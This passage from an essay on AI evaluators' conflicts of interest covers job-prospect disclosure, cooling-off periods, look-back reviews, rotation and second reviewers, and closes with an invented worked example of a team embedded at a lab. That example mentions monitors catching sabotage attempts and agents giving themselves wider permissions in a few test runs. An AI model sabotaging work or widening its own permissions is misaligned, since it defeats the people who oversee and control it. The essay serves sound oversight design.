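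5. If nobody else can do a particular task, the officer may let you finish it. The officer must record the reasons, and the public report must mention the exception. You may not lead the assessment, set thresholds, score unclear results or write conclusions.
6. The job prospect ends when you or the lab ends the discussion, or when 60 days have passed without any reply to your application. You may then work on later assessments of the lab, but you may not rejoin the current one.
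7. Every team member must confirm in writing, before the work starts and again before publication, that they have reported all job prospects at the lab from the past 12 months.
8. The organisation will not hold a notice against you in decisions about pay, promotion or references. Deliberately concealing a job prospect is misconduct.

The 30 days in the fourth paragraph are a compromise. The research on analysts found softer judgments over their last year, which would justify a much longer review. An organisation with good records could extend the review back to the start of the assessment, and should probably do so if the evaluator led it. The eighth paragraph protects people who report a prospect, but an evaluator who reports one still loses interesting work over a job she may not get.

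### A sample disclosure

The public report should explain what the organisation asked its staff, because a bare statement that there were no conflicts might mean only that nobody owned shares. The report should also describe any recusal without naming the person. The following text uses invented numbers.

> All six team members confirmed, before the assessment and again before publication, that they had reported any application to the company, discussion of work with it or offer from it in the past 12 months. One member reported a discussion that began in the second week, and left the assessment that day. A colleague with no such prospect rescored the 38 unclear runs that this member had classified, and changed three from failure to success. This raised the model's success rate from 11% to 12% (from 33 to 36 of 300 runs). The member who left took no part in writing the conclusions.

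Readers of this disclosure can see how much the rescored runs changed the result, so they don't have to guess how much to discount it, as the students did with the coins. They shouldn't conclude that the first evaluator was biased, because two careful people will often disagree about three unclear runs in 38. But if the success rate had crossed a threshold that required new safeguards, the organisation should have had a third person score the disputed runs before publishing.

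On a small team, people may still work out who stepped aside, especially if she joins the lab a few months later. The organisation should show her the disclosure before publishing it and could leave out the week the discussion began. It should keep the number of rescored runs and the effect on the result, because readers need those to judge the finding.

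## Cooling-off periods before joining a lab

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after an assessment during which the evaluator may not join the lab she assessed, or may join only under certain conditions. The job is worth less to her if she has to wait for it, so she has less reason to please the lab. Disclosure and recusal rules apply once an evaluator and a lab have been in contact about a job, but a cooling-off period can also influence an evaluator who hopes for a job and has told nobody.

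A one-year wait may not change the incentive by much, though. In the earlier example with invented numbers, softening a finding gained a researcher $30,000 in expected job value, against an expected loss of $10,000 from exposure. If the job's extra value builds up evenly over four years and she loses the first year, her expected gain falls to $22,500. That is still more than the expected loss, so only scruples would deter her. She would break even if the ban removed two-thirds of the job's extra value, which could happen if the lab refused to hold the job open.

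Existing rules in other fields restrict quite different things.

| Rule | Who is affected | What it restricts | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k) | Senior examiner of a particular bank | Paid work for that bank or its parent company | 1 year | Industry ban of up to 5 years, fine of up to $250,000, or both |
| Auditors, 15 U.S.C. § 78j-1(l) | Audit firms whose team member takes a top job at the client | The firm may not audit that client | 1 year before the audit begins | The firm loses the audit |
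| US officials, 18 U.S.C. § 207 | Executive branch officials, with an extra bar for senior ones | Contact with the government on behalf of others | 1 year, 2 years or permanent, depending on the matter | Prison or a civil penalty |
| Procurement officials, 41 U.S.C. § 2104 | Officials with key roles in contracts above $10 million | Paid work for the contractor | 1 year | Penalties for the official and the contractor |
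| Rating agencies, 15 U.S.C. § 78o-7(h) | Analysts who join a company they rated | Nothing; the agency reviews their past ratings | Ratings from the previous year | A revised rating if a conflict influenced it |
| UK business appointment rules | Civil servants, including AI Security Institute staff | Outside jobs that need approval | Up to 2 years | No criminal penalty |

### Which evaluators, labs and jobs

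The bank rule covers few people. It applies only to examiners who had continuing, broad and lead responsibility for one bank during at least two of their last twelve months in the job. The work must also have taken up much of their time and brought them into regular contact with the bank's staff. *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), published in the Federal Register, explains that the rule leaves out examiners who lead a review of one subject because the agencies that wrote it thought they were unlikely to develop the close relationship with a bank that Congress was worried about. The rule also leaves out examiners who make short visits or divide their time among many banks.

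This test would not cover nearly any of the embedded assessments so far if it were copied word for word. METR's three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI were too short, and so is Transluce's six-week pilot. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough, but its team is studying only one subject. The test might cover only the person leading METR's current work at Anthropic.

The SEC's version of the audit rule is much broader and covers anyone on the audit team who did more than ten hours of work. But hours are a poor measure of influence on an AI evaluation, because one person can choose a threshold in an afternoon. It would make more sense to cover everyone who chose tests, set thresholds, scored unclear results or wrote conclusions, however long they spent on it. The bank agencies planned to tell examiners in writing when they thought the rule applied to them. An evaluation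 organisation could do the same before an assessment starts, so people can turn down the role if they don't want the restriction.

A cooling-off rule is harder to apply to academics who study public models without a contract. A ban would cut many of them off from likely employers because of an uncommissioned paper, so disclosure seems more suitable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues more generally that the revolving door covers more than one practice.

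A cooling-off rule also has to specify which employers it covers. The bank examiner may not join the bank or a company that controls it, but may join another company with the same parent. Applied to Google DeepMind, this would rule out a job at its parent, Alphabet, but not at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The procurement rule makes a similar exception for divisions and affiliates whose products differ from those in the contract. A rule for AI should define this exception carefully, since a research team in another part of Google might work closely with DeepMind.

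A rule to protect independence should bar evaluators from joining the lab they assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period to protect trade secrets, which would apply to that lab's competitors. An organisation that adopted both would bar its evaluators from almost every frontier lab. The evidence on Moody's analysts suggests that such a broad restriction could do harm, because the prospect of working for a bank with no stake in their ratings seemed to make them more accurate. Barring evaluators only from the assessed lab keeps that incentive. A confidentiality agreement can protect the trade secrets, although a breach may be hard to prove.

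Rules also differ in which jobs they cover. *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2005) bars a former Federal Reserve examiner from taking pay from a bank she examined as an employee, officer, director or consultant. She may join a consulting firm that serves the bank if she does no work for the bank herself. An AI rule needs a similar provision, or an evaluator could advise a lab through a contractor the week after her report on it came out.

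Section 207 lets officials join any company but limits their contact with the government afterwards. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a defence firm. For a year she may not write to SEC staff for a client or sit in on a meeting with them, but she may advise colleagues behind the scenes. This hurts aspiring lobbyists, for whom contacts are a large part of what they sell, more than AI researchers, who mainly sell their technical skill. A researcher at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore join a lab straight after leaving, and § 207 would affect her very little. This kind of restriction is still useful for keeping a former evaluator from negotiating with her old colleagues about their next report.

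### Length, pay, exceptions and penalties

The US rules usually require a one-year wait, but the start date also matters. The Federal Register notice describes an examiner who oversaw a bank from May to October 2005 and left her agency on 1 January 2006. The year ran from her departure, so she could not join the bank until 2 January 2007, fifteen months after she stopped overseeing it. For AI evaluators, it would be fairer to count from their last day of work on the lab. Someone who then spent eight months on other projects before leaving would have four months left to wait.

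The right length is mostly a matter of judgment. A short period makes sense because labs replace their models every few months, so an evaluator's inside knowledge loses value quickly. But the studies of analysts found softer judgments throughout their last year before a move, which is a reason for a longer period. Six months might be enough after a short API test and a year after an embedded assessment. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight* suggests that professional loyalties may outlast cooling-off periods of one to two years. However, it discusses regulators who came from industry, so it is more relevant to evaluators who used to work at labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

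None of the three US statutes for former officials provides pay during the cooling-off period. The lack of pay is easier to defend when most other jobs remain open, as for a bank examiner who may join any bank except the one she oversaw. An evaluator barred from all frontier labs would have a much stronger claim to paid leave.

A rule also has to say who can grant exceptions. For bank examiners, the head of the agency must certify in writing that a waiver would not affect the integrity of its supervision, and the agencies expected to grant waivers only in special circumstances. Exceptions under § 207 have sometimes been much broader. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt positions where the senior-staff ban would cause an agency undue hardship, and the SEC's exemption, which lasted from 2003 to 2014, came to cover nearly its whole pay scale. An evaluation organisation's director may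 want to keep good relations with a lab, so the board would be a better choice to decide on exceptions. It could publish how many it granted each year and why.

The UK decides case by case instead of imposing a fixed ban. Senior civil servants must apply for approval before taking an outside job. Those in lower grades must apply only if their work raises a particular concern, such as official dealings with the prospective employer or access to its competitors' commercial secrets. Most people who test models at the AI Security Institute would probably have to apply before joining a lab. The government can approve the job, require a wait or attach conditions for up to two years after the civil servant leaves. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has handled cases involving the most senior officials, and departments decide the rest.

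This approach can distinguish a junior tester from the lead author of a damaging report. But the rules may influence an official's conduct less if she doesn't know, while assessing a lab, whether she will have to wait before joining it. The institute could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the conditions it normally sets for each role.

A fine is a weaker deterrent when the new employer can afford to reimburse it. A $250,000 fine might not deter someone whose lab job is worth $1.5 million more to her than the alternative. For a bank examiner, the possible ban from the whole industry for up to five years is probably a greater threat than the fine. The procurement law also penalises a contractor that knowingly hires an official too early. A similar rule seems sensible for AI, because the lab has more money than the evaluator and can check her assessment history before making an offer.

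### Barring the person or disqualifying the organisation

The audit rule lets an auditor join a client. But if she worked on the client's audit and becomes its chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer within a year, her old firm may not carry out the next audit. Congress wrote the rule to address a slightly different danger, that the firm's staff would defer to a former colleague who now prepares the accounts, but it also gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go.

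Disqualifying an evaluation organisation could be very disruptive because there are so few. Suppose each of six embedded evaluators has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and a third of those who leave join the lab they assessed. The chance that at least one joins the lab is then about 18% a year (1 − 0.967⁶). If every such move disqualified the organisation, it would lose access to that lab about once every five years, and another organisation would have to learn the lab's systems from the beginning.

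A lab could also exploit the rule by hiring one junior evaluator to get rid of an organisation whose reports it disliked. A company that tried this with its auditor would have to give someone from the audit team one of its top jobs. An AI version would need a similar limit, and could apply only when a former evaluator takes charge of the lab's safety claims or its dealings with outside evaluators. Even then, the regulator, not the lab, should be able to let the old organisation continue with a new team.

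Even with these limits, disqualification works better in a large market than in a small one. Its main advantage for AI is legal, because it doesn't forbid anyone to take a job. A law that requires an independent audit, such as Illinois SB 315, could include disqualification in its definition of independence without affecting evaluators' employment contracts.

### Look-back reviews

A look-back review also leaves people free to move. Since 2010, US law has required a rating agency to conduct one when a former analyst goes to work for a company whose rating she worked on in the year before the rating decision. The agency must determine whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if necessary.

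When an employee leaves an evaluation organisation to join a lab, the organisation could review every assessment of that lab she worked on in the year before she joined it. A colleague would recheck her judgments, as after a recusal, and read the correspondence about scope and redactions. The review should be automatic, because it would look like an accusation if managers ordered it only when they had doubts about someone.

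After an embedded assessment, much of the evidence stays at the lab, so the access agreement would need to require the lab to keep the logs for perhaps two years and let a reviewer back in. The lab may not like this, but it has hired someone whose earlier report readers may now doubt. If the review confirms the findings, the organisation should publish that result too, since it protects the person who moved.

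A look-back review happens only after customers and governments have relied on the report. Its deterrent effect is also uncertain, because Kempf had too few ratings from after the 2010 law to tell whether the law changed analysts' conduct.

### What a private evaluator can require

METR and Redwood Research are based in Berkeley, and California has unusually strict limits on non-compete agreements. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes almost any contract void to the extent that it stops someone from working in a lawful profession, with no general exception for reasonable or short restrictions on employees. An evaluation organisation therefore can't enforce an ordinary promise by a Californian employee not to join Anthropic for a year after leaving.

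In the leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court struck down an audit firm's clause that stopped a tax manager from serving his former clients for 18 months. He was still free to take a job with a client, so a clause forbidding that would be even harder to defend. Since 2024, workers have been able to sue an employer that tries to enforce a void clause, wherever they signed it. Including such a clause in a contract is itself unlawful, so an organisation shouldn't add one just to discourage people.

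An employer can still forbid staff to work for a lab while it employs them, so it could offer a departing evaluator several months of paid leave before her employment ends. She could refuse the leave or resign partway through. Withholding money she has already earned if she joins a lab would be risky, because in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965) the California Supreme Court refused to let a company cancel a retired employee's pension over a move to a competitor.

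English law is more flexible, since courts will enforce a restriction that goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest. An evaluator in London could argue that its reputation for independence is such an interest. The outcome would be uncertain, though, because the clauses that reach court more often protect trade secrets and customer relationships.

The organisation could instead ask the lab to promise not to hire the people who assess it. No-hire agreements raise antitrust problems, because labs and evaluators compete for the same researchers. In 2010, the US Department of Justice settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Such an agreement between competing employers can be a crime if it isn't part of a joint project. Courts are more tolerant when the restriction is reasonably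 necessary to a genuine joint project, which an assessment arguably is.

In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a no-hire clause that barred a consulting firm's customer from hiring any of the firm's employees for a year. The customer had hired someone who never worked on its project, and the court left open whether a narrower clause would be valid. A no-hire clause in an assessment contract would therefore be more likely to be enforced if it named the evaluators, covered only the assessed lab and lasted no longer than a year. An industry-wide pact among labs and evaluators would be much riskier legally. Each lab can also decide on its own not to recruit from a team that is assessing it, and announce that policy.

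A legislature has more freedom than any of these organisations to impose a cooling-off period. Section 16600 applies to contracts, so it wouldn't prevent California from requiring one for evaluators by statute. Congress could require one nationwide, as it did for bank examiners.

### What happened when governments imposed restrictions

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied how officials respond to the senior-staff ban in § 207, which begins at a fixed level of base pay ($172,400 in 2021). They used about 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021. If officials care about their freedom to change jobs, unusually many should earn just under the threshold.

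The researchers compared the actual number of people at each salary with an estimate of the number without the ban. In 33 agencies, they found clearly more people than expected just below the threshold. They estimate that 49% of the staff in these agencies respond to the incentive and give up about $6,400 a year on average. At the SEC, the excess appeared only after the agency lost its exemption in 2014. People close to the threshold also received fewer promotions and smaller raises, but no fewer performance bonuses, which suggests they were keeping their pay down rather than doing worse work.

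The size of the effect is uncertain. The figures above come from the October 2023 draft of *Closing the Revolving Door*. The July 2023 draft estimated that 31% of staff respond and that they give up $11,000 in pay. Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. In both drafts, many officials give up pay to avoid the restriction. Congressional staff seem to have done the same. PoliSciData summarises a study in which staff who kept their pay below a similar cutoff were more likely to become lobbyists.

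An evaluation organisation that used a cutoff might see similar behaviour. If its ban applied only to people who had spent two months on an assessment, some might leave after seven weeks. If it covered only team leaders, someone who wanted a lab job might decline to lead but still make most of the decisions. This is another reason to base the ban on the decisions people make, and to have the conflict officer settle who is covered before the work begins.

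The study also found that after 2014, SEC enforcement lawyers just above the threshold, who were now subject to the ban, brought more cases than those just below it. They were also more likely to contest cases in court instead of settling. This is fairly good evidence that a less valuable outside job made officials stricter. But lawyers could partly choose which side of the threshold to be on, and after 2014 about 94% of those near it were below it. The few above it may have been people who cared less about leaving and would have become stricter anyway.

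Some supporting evidence comes from municipal finance. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Brancaccio and Kang (2025) of state laws that restricted the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds. The bonds became simpler after the laws took effect, which is consistent with underwriters having less influence over the officials. Other evidence is mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that restrictions on utility commissioners lowered industrial electricity prices only temporarily and did not affect household prices.

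Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to estimate the effects of other policies. Extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by about 0.2%. Doubling the expected cost of leniency, for example through closer monitoring, would reduce leniency by 50% but would also reduce recruitment by 4.1%.

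The model makes many assumptions, and doubling the cost of leniency may be much harder than adding a year to a ban, so these figures don't show that monitoring is a hundred times better value than a ban. The ban's modelled effect is small partly because officials can stay below the threshold and § 207 doesn't stop them from taking the job. A rule that evaluators couldn't avoid, and that kept them out of the lab altogether, would probably affect both leniency and recruitment more.

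### The cost of paid leave for 50 people

An organisation's yearly cost of paid leave is

N × t × s × d × w

where N is the number of staff, t the share who leave each year, s the share of leavers who get the leave, d its length in years and w the yearly cost of employing one person.

The hypothetical evaluator in this example has 50 staff and 10% yearly turnover, close to the 9.7% exit rate in the federal payroll data. Average pay is $350,000, the middle of METR's advertised research range, and taxes and benefits add an assumed 15%. Each person therefore costs $402,500 a year, and the whole staff costs $20.1 million. The shares of leavers who join labs are invented.

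| Who gets paid leave | Length | Person-years | Yearly cost | Share of staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five leavers | 12 months | 5.0 | $2.01 million | 10% |
| Leavers who join any frontier lab (one in three) | 12 months | 1.7 | $671,000 | 3.3% |
| Leavers who join any frontier lab (one in three) | 6 months | 0.8 | $335,000 | 1.7% |
| Leavers who join a lab they recently assessed (one in five) | 6 months | 0.5 | $201,000 | 1.0% |

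The cost doubles if turnover is 20%. It comes on top of the replacements' salaries, though people on leave could still write up methods or train new staff. The cheaper versions could make a lab job slightly more attractive, because someone who leaves for a lab gets up to a year's pay, while someone who leaves for a university gets nothing. The lab could repay the cost, but then an organisation that refuses money from labs would be accepting some, so donors or a government would be a better source.

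A look-back review costs far less. If a colleague spends ten working days reviewing the assessments of each person who joins a lab, and 1.7 such moves happen a year, the reviews cost about $30,000 a year.

### Deterring recruits and delaying safety work

The main objection to a ban is that few people can do evaluation work, and some of them would turn down a job that limited where they could work next. Fisman and colleagues found a similar effect among US state legislators, using laws that states adopted at different times. After a state restricted lobbying by former legislators, the share who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. But the number of new candidates per race fell by 0.14, or about 15% of the average of 0.92.

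Moderate and independent candidates became scarcer relative to partisan ones, which fits a model where people with strong convictions care less about later pay. A ban might similarly leave more evaluators who distrust the labs and would never work for one, and fewer who are undecided. Their reports could then be too harsh on the labs rather than too lenient. Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on candidates' qualifications, and they cite a study of Italian local politicians in which restrictions raised the average level of education.

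Legislators aren't a close match for AI researchers, so it helps to estimate how much a ban would cost an evaluator. In the simplest version of the model in *Closing the Revolving Door*, the share of her pay that she would give up each year to avoid a restriction is

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is her yearly chance of leaving for the restricted job, θ is that job's pay relative to her present pay, and τ is the share of her remaining earnings there that the restriction would cost her. She discounts future income at a yearly rate of r, and her pay grows at a yearly rate of μ. Suppose she has a 3.3% chance of moving to a lab in any year, the lab pays twice her present pay, and a one-year ban costs her one of 30 remaining years of lab pay. With the paper's discount rate of 10% and average raise of 4.1%, the result is about 3.8% of her pay, or $13,000 a year on a salary of $350,000.

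If she could spend that year in another job at her old salary, she would lose only the difference in pay, and the figure would fall to 1.9%. An organisation could offset that modest deterrent with a small raise. But the estimate assumes that the lab would still hire her a year later, and it leaves out equity that might rise quickly in value. People may also dislike a restriction more than its financial cost would suggest.

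A ban may also help evaluation organisations keep experienced staff for longer. Fisman and colleagues found that legislators became 3.7 percentage points more likely to run again, from a base of 78%. They count this as a cost because elections became less competitive, but an organisation that struggles to keep its best testers might welcome a similar effect on its staff.

The objection is also that labs need people who know how to find flaws in their models. Banks took less risk after hiring former regulators, according to Shive and Forster, so delaying similar moves to labs could make labs less safe for a time. In the 50-person example, a one-year ban on joining any frontier lab would postpone about 1.7 person-years of work at labs each year. Much of that skill would be useful in the meantime at, for instance, another evaluator or a university. A delay could still be harmful if a lab urgently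 needed someone to repair its monitoring after an accident, and that would be a good reason for the board to grant an exception.

Both parts of the objection are much stronger against a ban on joining any lab than against a ban on joining only the lab that the evaluator assessed. But the two bans are nearly the same for an experienced evaluator who has worked on several labs' models within a year. An organisation could avoid this by assigning each person to one or two labs at a time, so that they could still join the others.

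## Pay, rotation, second reviewers and a worked policy

An evaluation organisation can also leave its staff free to join any lab and try to reduce the temptation or the harm it can do. Paying staff more makes a lab job less attractive. Rotation, second reviewers, published data and outside assignment mostly make it harder for one person's leniency to affect the published finding.

### Paying evaluators more

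A raise gives an evaluator less reason to soften findings, because it narrows the gap between her present job and a lab job and gives her more to lose if someone exposes her. In the earlier example with invented numbers, softening a finding gained a researcher $30,000 in expected job value, against an expected loss of $10,000 at a 1% risk of exposure. Suppose her employer pays her $100,000 a year more for the four years in the example, and would dismiss her if it caught her. The expected gain falls to $22,000 and the expected loss rises to $14,000, so she would still come out ahead by softening the finding. She would break even at a raise of about $167,000 a year.

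Giving that raise to all 50 people in the earlier hypothetical organisation would cost $9.6 million a year with taxes and benefits, almost half of its current staff costs. Giving it only to six embedded evaluators would cost $1.15 million, but their colleagues might resent it.

US financial regulators are a precedent for competitive pay. Congress lets the SEC and the federal bank regulators set pay outside the general civil service scale, partly so that they can compete with private employers. METR's advertised salaries already come close to the labs'.

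Higher pay would also give evaluators less reason to impress labs that reward rigour. Raising pay is probably most useful for keeping experienced people, and it's an expensive way to stop evaluators from softening their findings.

### Rotation between labs

Rotation moves evaluators to another lab after a fixed time, before they get too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The commission normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave that audit after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm.

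Banking shows why familiarity matters. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest US banks, commissioned Columbia University professor David Beim to review its work. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, Beim found that examiners based inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs. They often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process" and were reluctant to press banks to change.

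PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) adds that a number of staff thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These are staff opinions, and Beim had no measure of how lenient any examination was. But the staff describe deference that came from needing the bankers' cooperation, which a ban on joining banks would not have addressed.

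The supervisor's remark also raises a doubt about rotation. If deference can set in within three weeks, rotating people out after five or seven years is far too late. If newcomers learn deference from their colleagues, replacing one person at a time may not change much.

With shorter tours, a team would lose a lot of knowledge. If a newcomer needs three months to learn a lab's systems, she spends a quarter of a one-year tour learning them, but only an eighth of a two-year tour. In a six-person team with staggered two-year tours, someone would leave every four months. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks six people can't audit a frontier lab. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners as well as rotating staff.

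Labs may also share less with people who will soon move to a competitor. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's team because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies.

Rotating evaluators between labs does little to reduce the conflict of interest created by jobs they hope to get. An evaluator can still apply to a lab she has left, and each assignment introduces her to another possible employer. Frequent moves also make a cooling-off period more restrictive, because they increase the number of labs she must wait to join. Two-year assignments seem a reasonable compromise, since she would then have assessed at most two labs in any one year.

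### Reviewers outside the lab

A second reviewer rechecks the embedded team's judgments without working alongside the lab's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews by colleagues who aren't embedded, both to offset long-term closeness to a lab and to replace rotation where an organisation has too few people for it. There are precedents in auditing, where one partner reviews another's audit, and at Moody's, where a separate team monitored other analysts' ratings.

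The reviewer should rescore every unclear run if possible. Suppose an evaluator scored 100 unclear runs and was too lenient on 5. A reviewer who rescored 20 at random would have about a one in three chance of missing all 5. Rescoring all 100 might take her a week.

Access is the main obstacle to second review. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but also excludes the colleagues best able to check the findings. An access agreement should therefore name at least one reviewer who may enter the lab and read the team's records.

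The reviewer may also have ties of her own. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under an accountant's standard of independence. Accounting has far more firms to choose from, so applying its standard to a whole evaluation organisation could leave nobody qualified. But such ties are a good reason to sometimes choose a reviewer from a university or another evaluator.

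A reviewer also needs the right to publish her disagreement. Beim said that senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to remove the remark about capture from his report. He refused, though an employee in his position might have agreed.

### Fixing the criteria and publishing the data

Publishing transcripts, scores and scoring rules lets outsiders do some of the second reviewer's work. Biased evaluators are then more likely to be caught, even if nobody knows who wants a lab job. This works best if the team sets its criteria before the evaluation starts. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, a policy for assessing medical AI, requires assessors to lock their test scenarios and scoring criteria before they review a system's output. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a safety claim that evaluators try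 to verify or falsify. This gives evaluators less freedom to choose an easier question, though somebody still has to choose the claims.

Publishing data can reveal vulnerabilities and let test questions end up in a model's training data. Labs also want some of the data removed. After their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research described their methods and evidence, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's report on four labs left out some context without marking each omission. An embedded team could publish the scores, mark every omission and leave the full transcripts at the lab, where the second reviewer can read them.

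### Assigning evaluators to labs

Labs now usually choose their own evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose and pay their assessors creates a conflict of interest that licensing doesn't remove. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, large developers would have to use licensed verification organisations, but would typically still select and pay them.

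If a regulator chose which organisation evaluates each lab, an organisation would not lose work by annoying a lab. The regulator could also exclude evaluators who have a job prospect at the lab. Assigning evaluators by lot shortly before the work starts would make it hard for them to arrange to assess a lab they hope to join. The Connecticut pilot that Kalkar and colleagues describe lets the state approve up to five organisations, which would be enough for a draw.

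International nuclear inspections are a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency designates its own inspectors, but a state must consent to each one, in part to protect industrial secrets. A lab with a similar veto could keep refusing strict evaluators until it got a lenient one, so the regulator should limit refusals and publish how many each lab makes.

Random assignment may send a biosecurity expert to test agent monitoring, so each evaluator should be drawn from those with the right skills. There are so few evaluators that this may leave only one or two people to choose from. Random assignment also doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to work at the lab she is assigned to.

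LawAI would instead require labs to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess the risks. An evaluator working for an insurer could still hope for a lab job, but the insurer would lose money if she understated a danger, so it would have reason to check her work.

### Choosing between the measures

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, compare three of these safeguards. Cooling-off periods reduce the incentive to soften findings in the hope of a job, rotation reduces familiarity, and disclosure makes other ties visible. But cooling-off periods also make recruitment harder, and rotation means losing knowledge of a lab's systems. Charnock and colleagues favour proportionate disclosure over excluding everyone with past connections to a lab, because there are so few experts.

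The argument that conflict-of-interest rules would exclude too many experts seems right about past connections, which many good evaluators have. It is weaker for evaluators who are currently discussing a job with a lab, because taking one person off that lab's work for a few months shrinks the expert pool much less than excluding everyone who ever worked there.

Their version of rotation also needs adapting, because they suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews but recommend continuous assessments, which have no natural break for changing evaluators. Evaluators on a continuous team would need a time limit, such as the two-year tours above.

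### Six evaluators inside a lab

Suppose a six-person team based in California works inside a lab for a year and reports at the end of every third month. All names and numbers here are invented. The team follows the model clause on job prospects set out earlier, along with four other rules:

- Nobody on the team may own shares in the lab or have a right to receive them.
- A reviewer from outside the team may enter the lab and recheck its work.
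- Anyone who steps aside stays off the team at least until the next quarterly report is out.
- If someone joins the lab, the reviewer re-examines their work on it from the previous year.

**Ruth has an open offer from the lab.** She reports it before the work begins. The conflict officer tells her to decline it or stay off the team, and she declines it in writing. The lab could renew the offer at any time, so for the first quarter she runs tests but doesn't set thresholds, score unclear results or write conclusions. The team writes in its first report:

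> One member had a job offer from the company and declined it before the assessment began. This member did not set thresholds, score unclear results or write conclusions this quarter.

Ruth had tested the lab's public model a few months earlier, while the offer was open. Nobody had asked her about offers then, so the reviewer also rechecks that work, and the organisation adds a note with the result to the old report.

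**Tom has unvested equity.** He used to work at the lab, which promised him 4,000 shares if it lists on the stock market. At $300 each, they would be worth $1.2 million. He can't sell them before he starts, as an ordinary shareholder could, because he doesn't own them yet. A report that made the listing 1 percentage point less likely would cost him $12,000 in expected value. He could give up the award, but few people would. He therefore leaves the team, and a colleague replaces him a month later. First he spends two days explaining how the lab's monitoring works, which the team discloses:

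> A former employee who may receive shares in the company explained its monitoring system to us. He ran no tests and saw no results or drafts.

Tom has never assessed the lab, so there are no earlier findings to recheck. If the award had come to light in month five, the reviewer would have had to recheck everything he had done, and the team would have had to publish the outcome.

In month four, a manager at the lab asks Nadia whether she would consider a job, and she agrees to an interview. She stops work that day and tells the conflict officer. The recheck covers work from 30 days before the manager's approach onward, so it includes part of month three and the report that the team has already published.

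In that report, the team wrote that the lab's monitor had caught 182 of 200 sabotage attempts, or 91%, which supported the lab's claim of at least 90%. Nadia had scored 40 unclear runs. The reviewer disagrees with her on four that she counted as caught. A third person scores those four without seeing either verdict and sides with the reviewer on three. The team publishes a correction at once:

> A member left this assessment after agreeing to an interview at the company. We rechecked 40 unclear runs that this member had scored and changed three of the scores. This lowered the number of attempts the monitor caught from 182 of 200 (91%) to 179 (89.5%). Our tests therefore do not support the company's claim that the monitor catches at least 90% of attempts.

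Three changed scores don't show that Nadia was biased. With 200 runs, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so neither figure is enough to tell whether the monitor's true rate is above 90%. If the team had given that margin in the first report, the three changes would have mattered less. The lab turns Nadia down in month five. She stays off the team until the second report is out and returns in month seven.

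**Paul joins the lab in month nine.** He applied in month seven, stopped work that day and left the organisation a month later. The reviewer rechecked his latest judgments when he stepped aside. Now she re-examines all his work for the first two reports, which takes her ten working days. The team writes in its third report:

> A former member has joined the company. He left the assessment on the day he applied. A reviewer outside the team is re-examining his earlier work, and we will publish the result next quarter.

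The reviewer finds no fault with Paul's scores. But she notices that in month five he dropped a planned test of whether AI agents could give themselves wider permissions, with only the note "low priority". He may have been right, since the team was short of people. His former colleagues run the test in month ten, and the agents succeed in 3 of 50 attempts. In the fourth report, the team writes:

> The review confirmed the former member's scores in our first two reports. It also led us to run a test he had planned and then dropped, in which agents gave themselves wider permissions in 3 of 50 attempts. We have recommended a fix and will check it next quarter.

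The organisation loses about 8 of the team's 72 person-months to the policy. Tom's place is empty for one month, Nadia is away for nearly three, and Paul does no work on the lab in his last month. The reviewer spends a day a week on the team's work all year, plus the ten days on Paul's.

### A lighter policy and a stricter one

A lighter policy would rely on disclosure and limited duties, which is close to what Charnock and colleagues favour. A stricter one would keep people with ties off the team and make them wait before joining the lab.

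| Member | Lighter policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
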